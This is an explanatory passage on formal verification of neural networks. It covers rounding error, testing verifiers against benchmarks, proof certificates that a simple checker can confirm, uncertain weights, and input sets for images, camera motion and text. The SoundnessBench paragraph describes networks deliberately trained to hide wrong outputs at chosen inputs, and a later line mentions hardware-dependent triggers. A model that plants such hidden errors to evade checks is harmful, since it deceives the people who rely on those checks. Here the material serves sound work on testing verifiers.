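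One proposed remedy for rounding error is to restrict the network to coarse values. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, every weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple. Training an accurate, robust network under this restriction is difficult, and by 2020 it had been studied much less than training ordinary networks.

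### Testing the verifier

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. One way to find them is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. In the competition's 3-SAT benchmark, half of the 100 formulas have a solution. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses 26 networks that resemble ordinary classifiers. They were trained to be wrong at chosen inputs but robust almost everywhere else, so that standard attacks would miss the planted errors. The networks contain 206 of these counterexamples, and a verifier that reports "safe" for a ball containing one is unsound. The competition's benchmark of 50 false properties came from the same idea. The α,β-CROWN team proposed that benchmark, so their tool's perfect score on it is weaker evidence than its competitors' failures.

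Passing such tests doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, just as surviving attacks doesn't prove that a network is robust. Proving the verifier itself correct would guarantee its soundness, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can instead write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree of case splits. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction.

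For the example network with τ = 1 and ε = 0.2, one leaf is the ordering x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, where the output is 2(x₁ − x₃). An unsafe input would need

2x₁ − 2x₃ > 1.

The input limits are x₁ ≤ 0.2 and −x₃ ≤ 0.2. Multiplying both by 2 and adding them gives

2x₁ − 2x₃ ≤ 0.8,

which contradicts the first inequality. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, and then confirm that the six leaves cover every ordering. It doesn't need to know how the verifier found the multipliers.

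*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions, so that the checker makes no rounding errors and nobody has to trust the solver. Checking one leaf is fast, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

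The number of leaves is the larger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof from Marabou can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Proving that the output of the fifty-copy network from the section on exact methods never exceeds 50 means splitting 25 of the copies in every branch. With six leaves per copy, the proof would have 6²⁵ leaves unless it used cutting planes.

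The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have since built a checker that is itself formally certified. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present a verifier that writes proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. They report that it produces valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and verifies faster or more broadly than existing tools with comparable proofs.

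Few verifiers produce proofs, and the competition did not yet require them in 2026. Even a checked proof applies only to real-number arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out a trigger that depends on the machine running the network.

### Weights known only within a tolerance

Memory faults, radiation and analog hardware can change a network's weights after verification. A stronger certificate would cover every combination of permitted inputs and weights, but this makes verification harder. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether an unsafe combination exists is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

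With fixed weights, verification becomes a linear program once each ReLU is set to on or off. With uncertain weights, each layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, so the constraints become polynomial. The result does not depend on ReLUs, since Wurm proves it for networks with no nonlinear units, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed. The result also holds when each weight can vary only within a very narrow range.

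The worst case is still easy to compute for the example network if only its six output weights are uncertain, because increasing any of them never lowers the output. If each weight can lie anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01, the largest output at ε = 0.2 is 0.808, so with τ = 1, r* falls from 0.2 to 0.192. For other networks, interval propagation can still quickly give a sound but looser bound by multiplying ranges of weights by ranges of activations.

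### Changes outside the stated set

A certificate covers only the inputs in its specification. The example network with τ = 1 is robust in the ball of radius 0.2 around (0, 0, 0), but at (0.3, 0, −0.3) its output is 1.2, which is unsafe.

For images, small norm balls exclude many realistic changes, such as a slight rotation or camera movement. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge, so an ℓ∞ ball needs radius 1 to include the shifted image. That ball contains every possible image, so no classifier that uses more than one label is robust on it.

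Verifiers can work with other input sets, however. One competition benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues attribute to the Marabou team, puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier, and the verifier treats the two as one network. The generative network takes a digit and a few numbers that control the slant of the image. The input set is a ball of these control numbers instead of a ball of pixel values. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 65 of the benchmark's 72 properties and refuted the other seven. Such a proof covers the slanted digits that the generative network can produce, which may not include every slanted digit a person might write.

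The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera motion in a room. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves or turns. These ranges again form a box, but with a different width for each pixel. The box can contain images that no camera position produces. For example, if one pixel darkens exactly as its neighbour brightens, the box also allows both to be bright. A proof is still valid for every real camera position in the range, but a counterexample may not correspond to any of them.

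In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of MetaRoom's 100 instances and found counterexamples to five. But the camera movements are extremely small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. MetaRoom therefore shows that verifiers can handle camera motion, but it has not yet shown that they can do so at the scale of a working robot's movements.

Text needs another kind of input set because there is no obvious distance between sentences. The designers of the competition's text benchmark altered characters and words in each sentence, had a language model rephrase it, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box containing those lists. A certificate covers every version they generated and many points that match no sentence, but a rephrasing they did not generate can lie outside the box.
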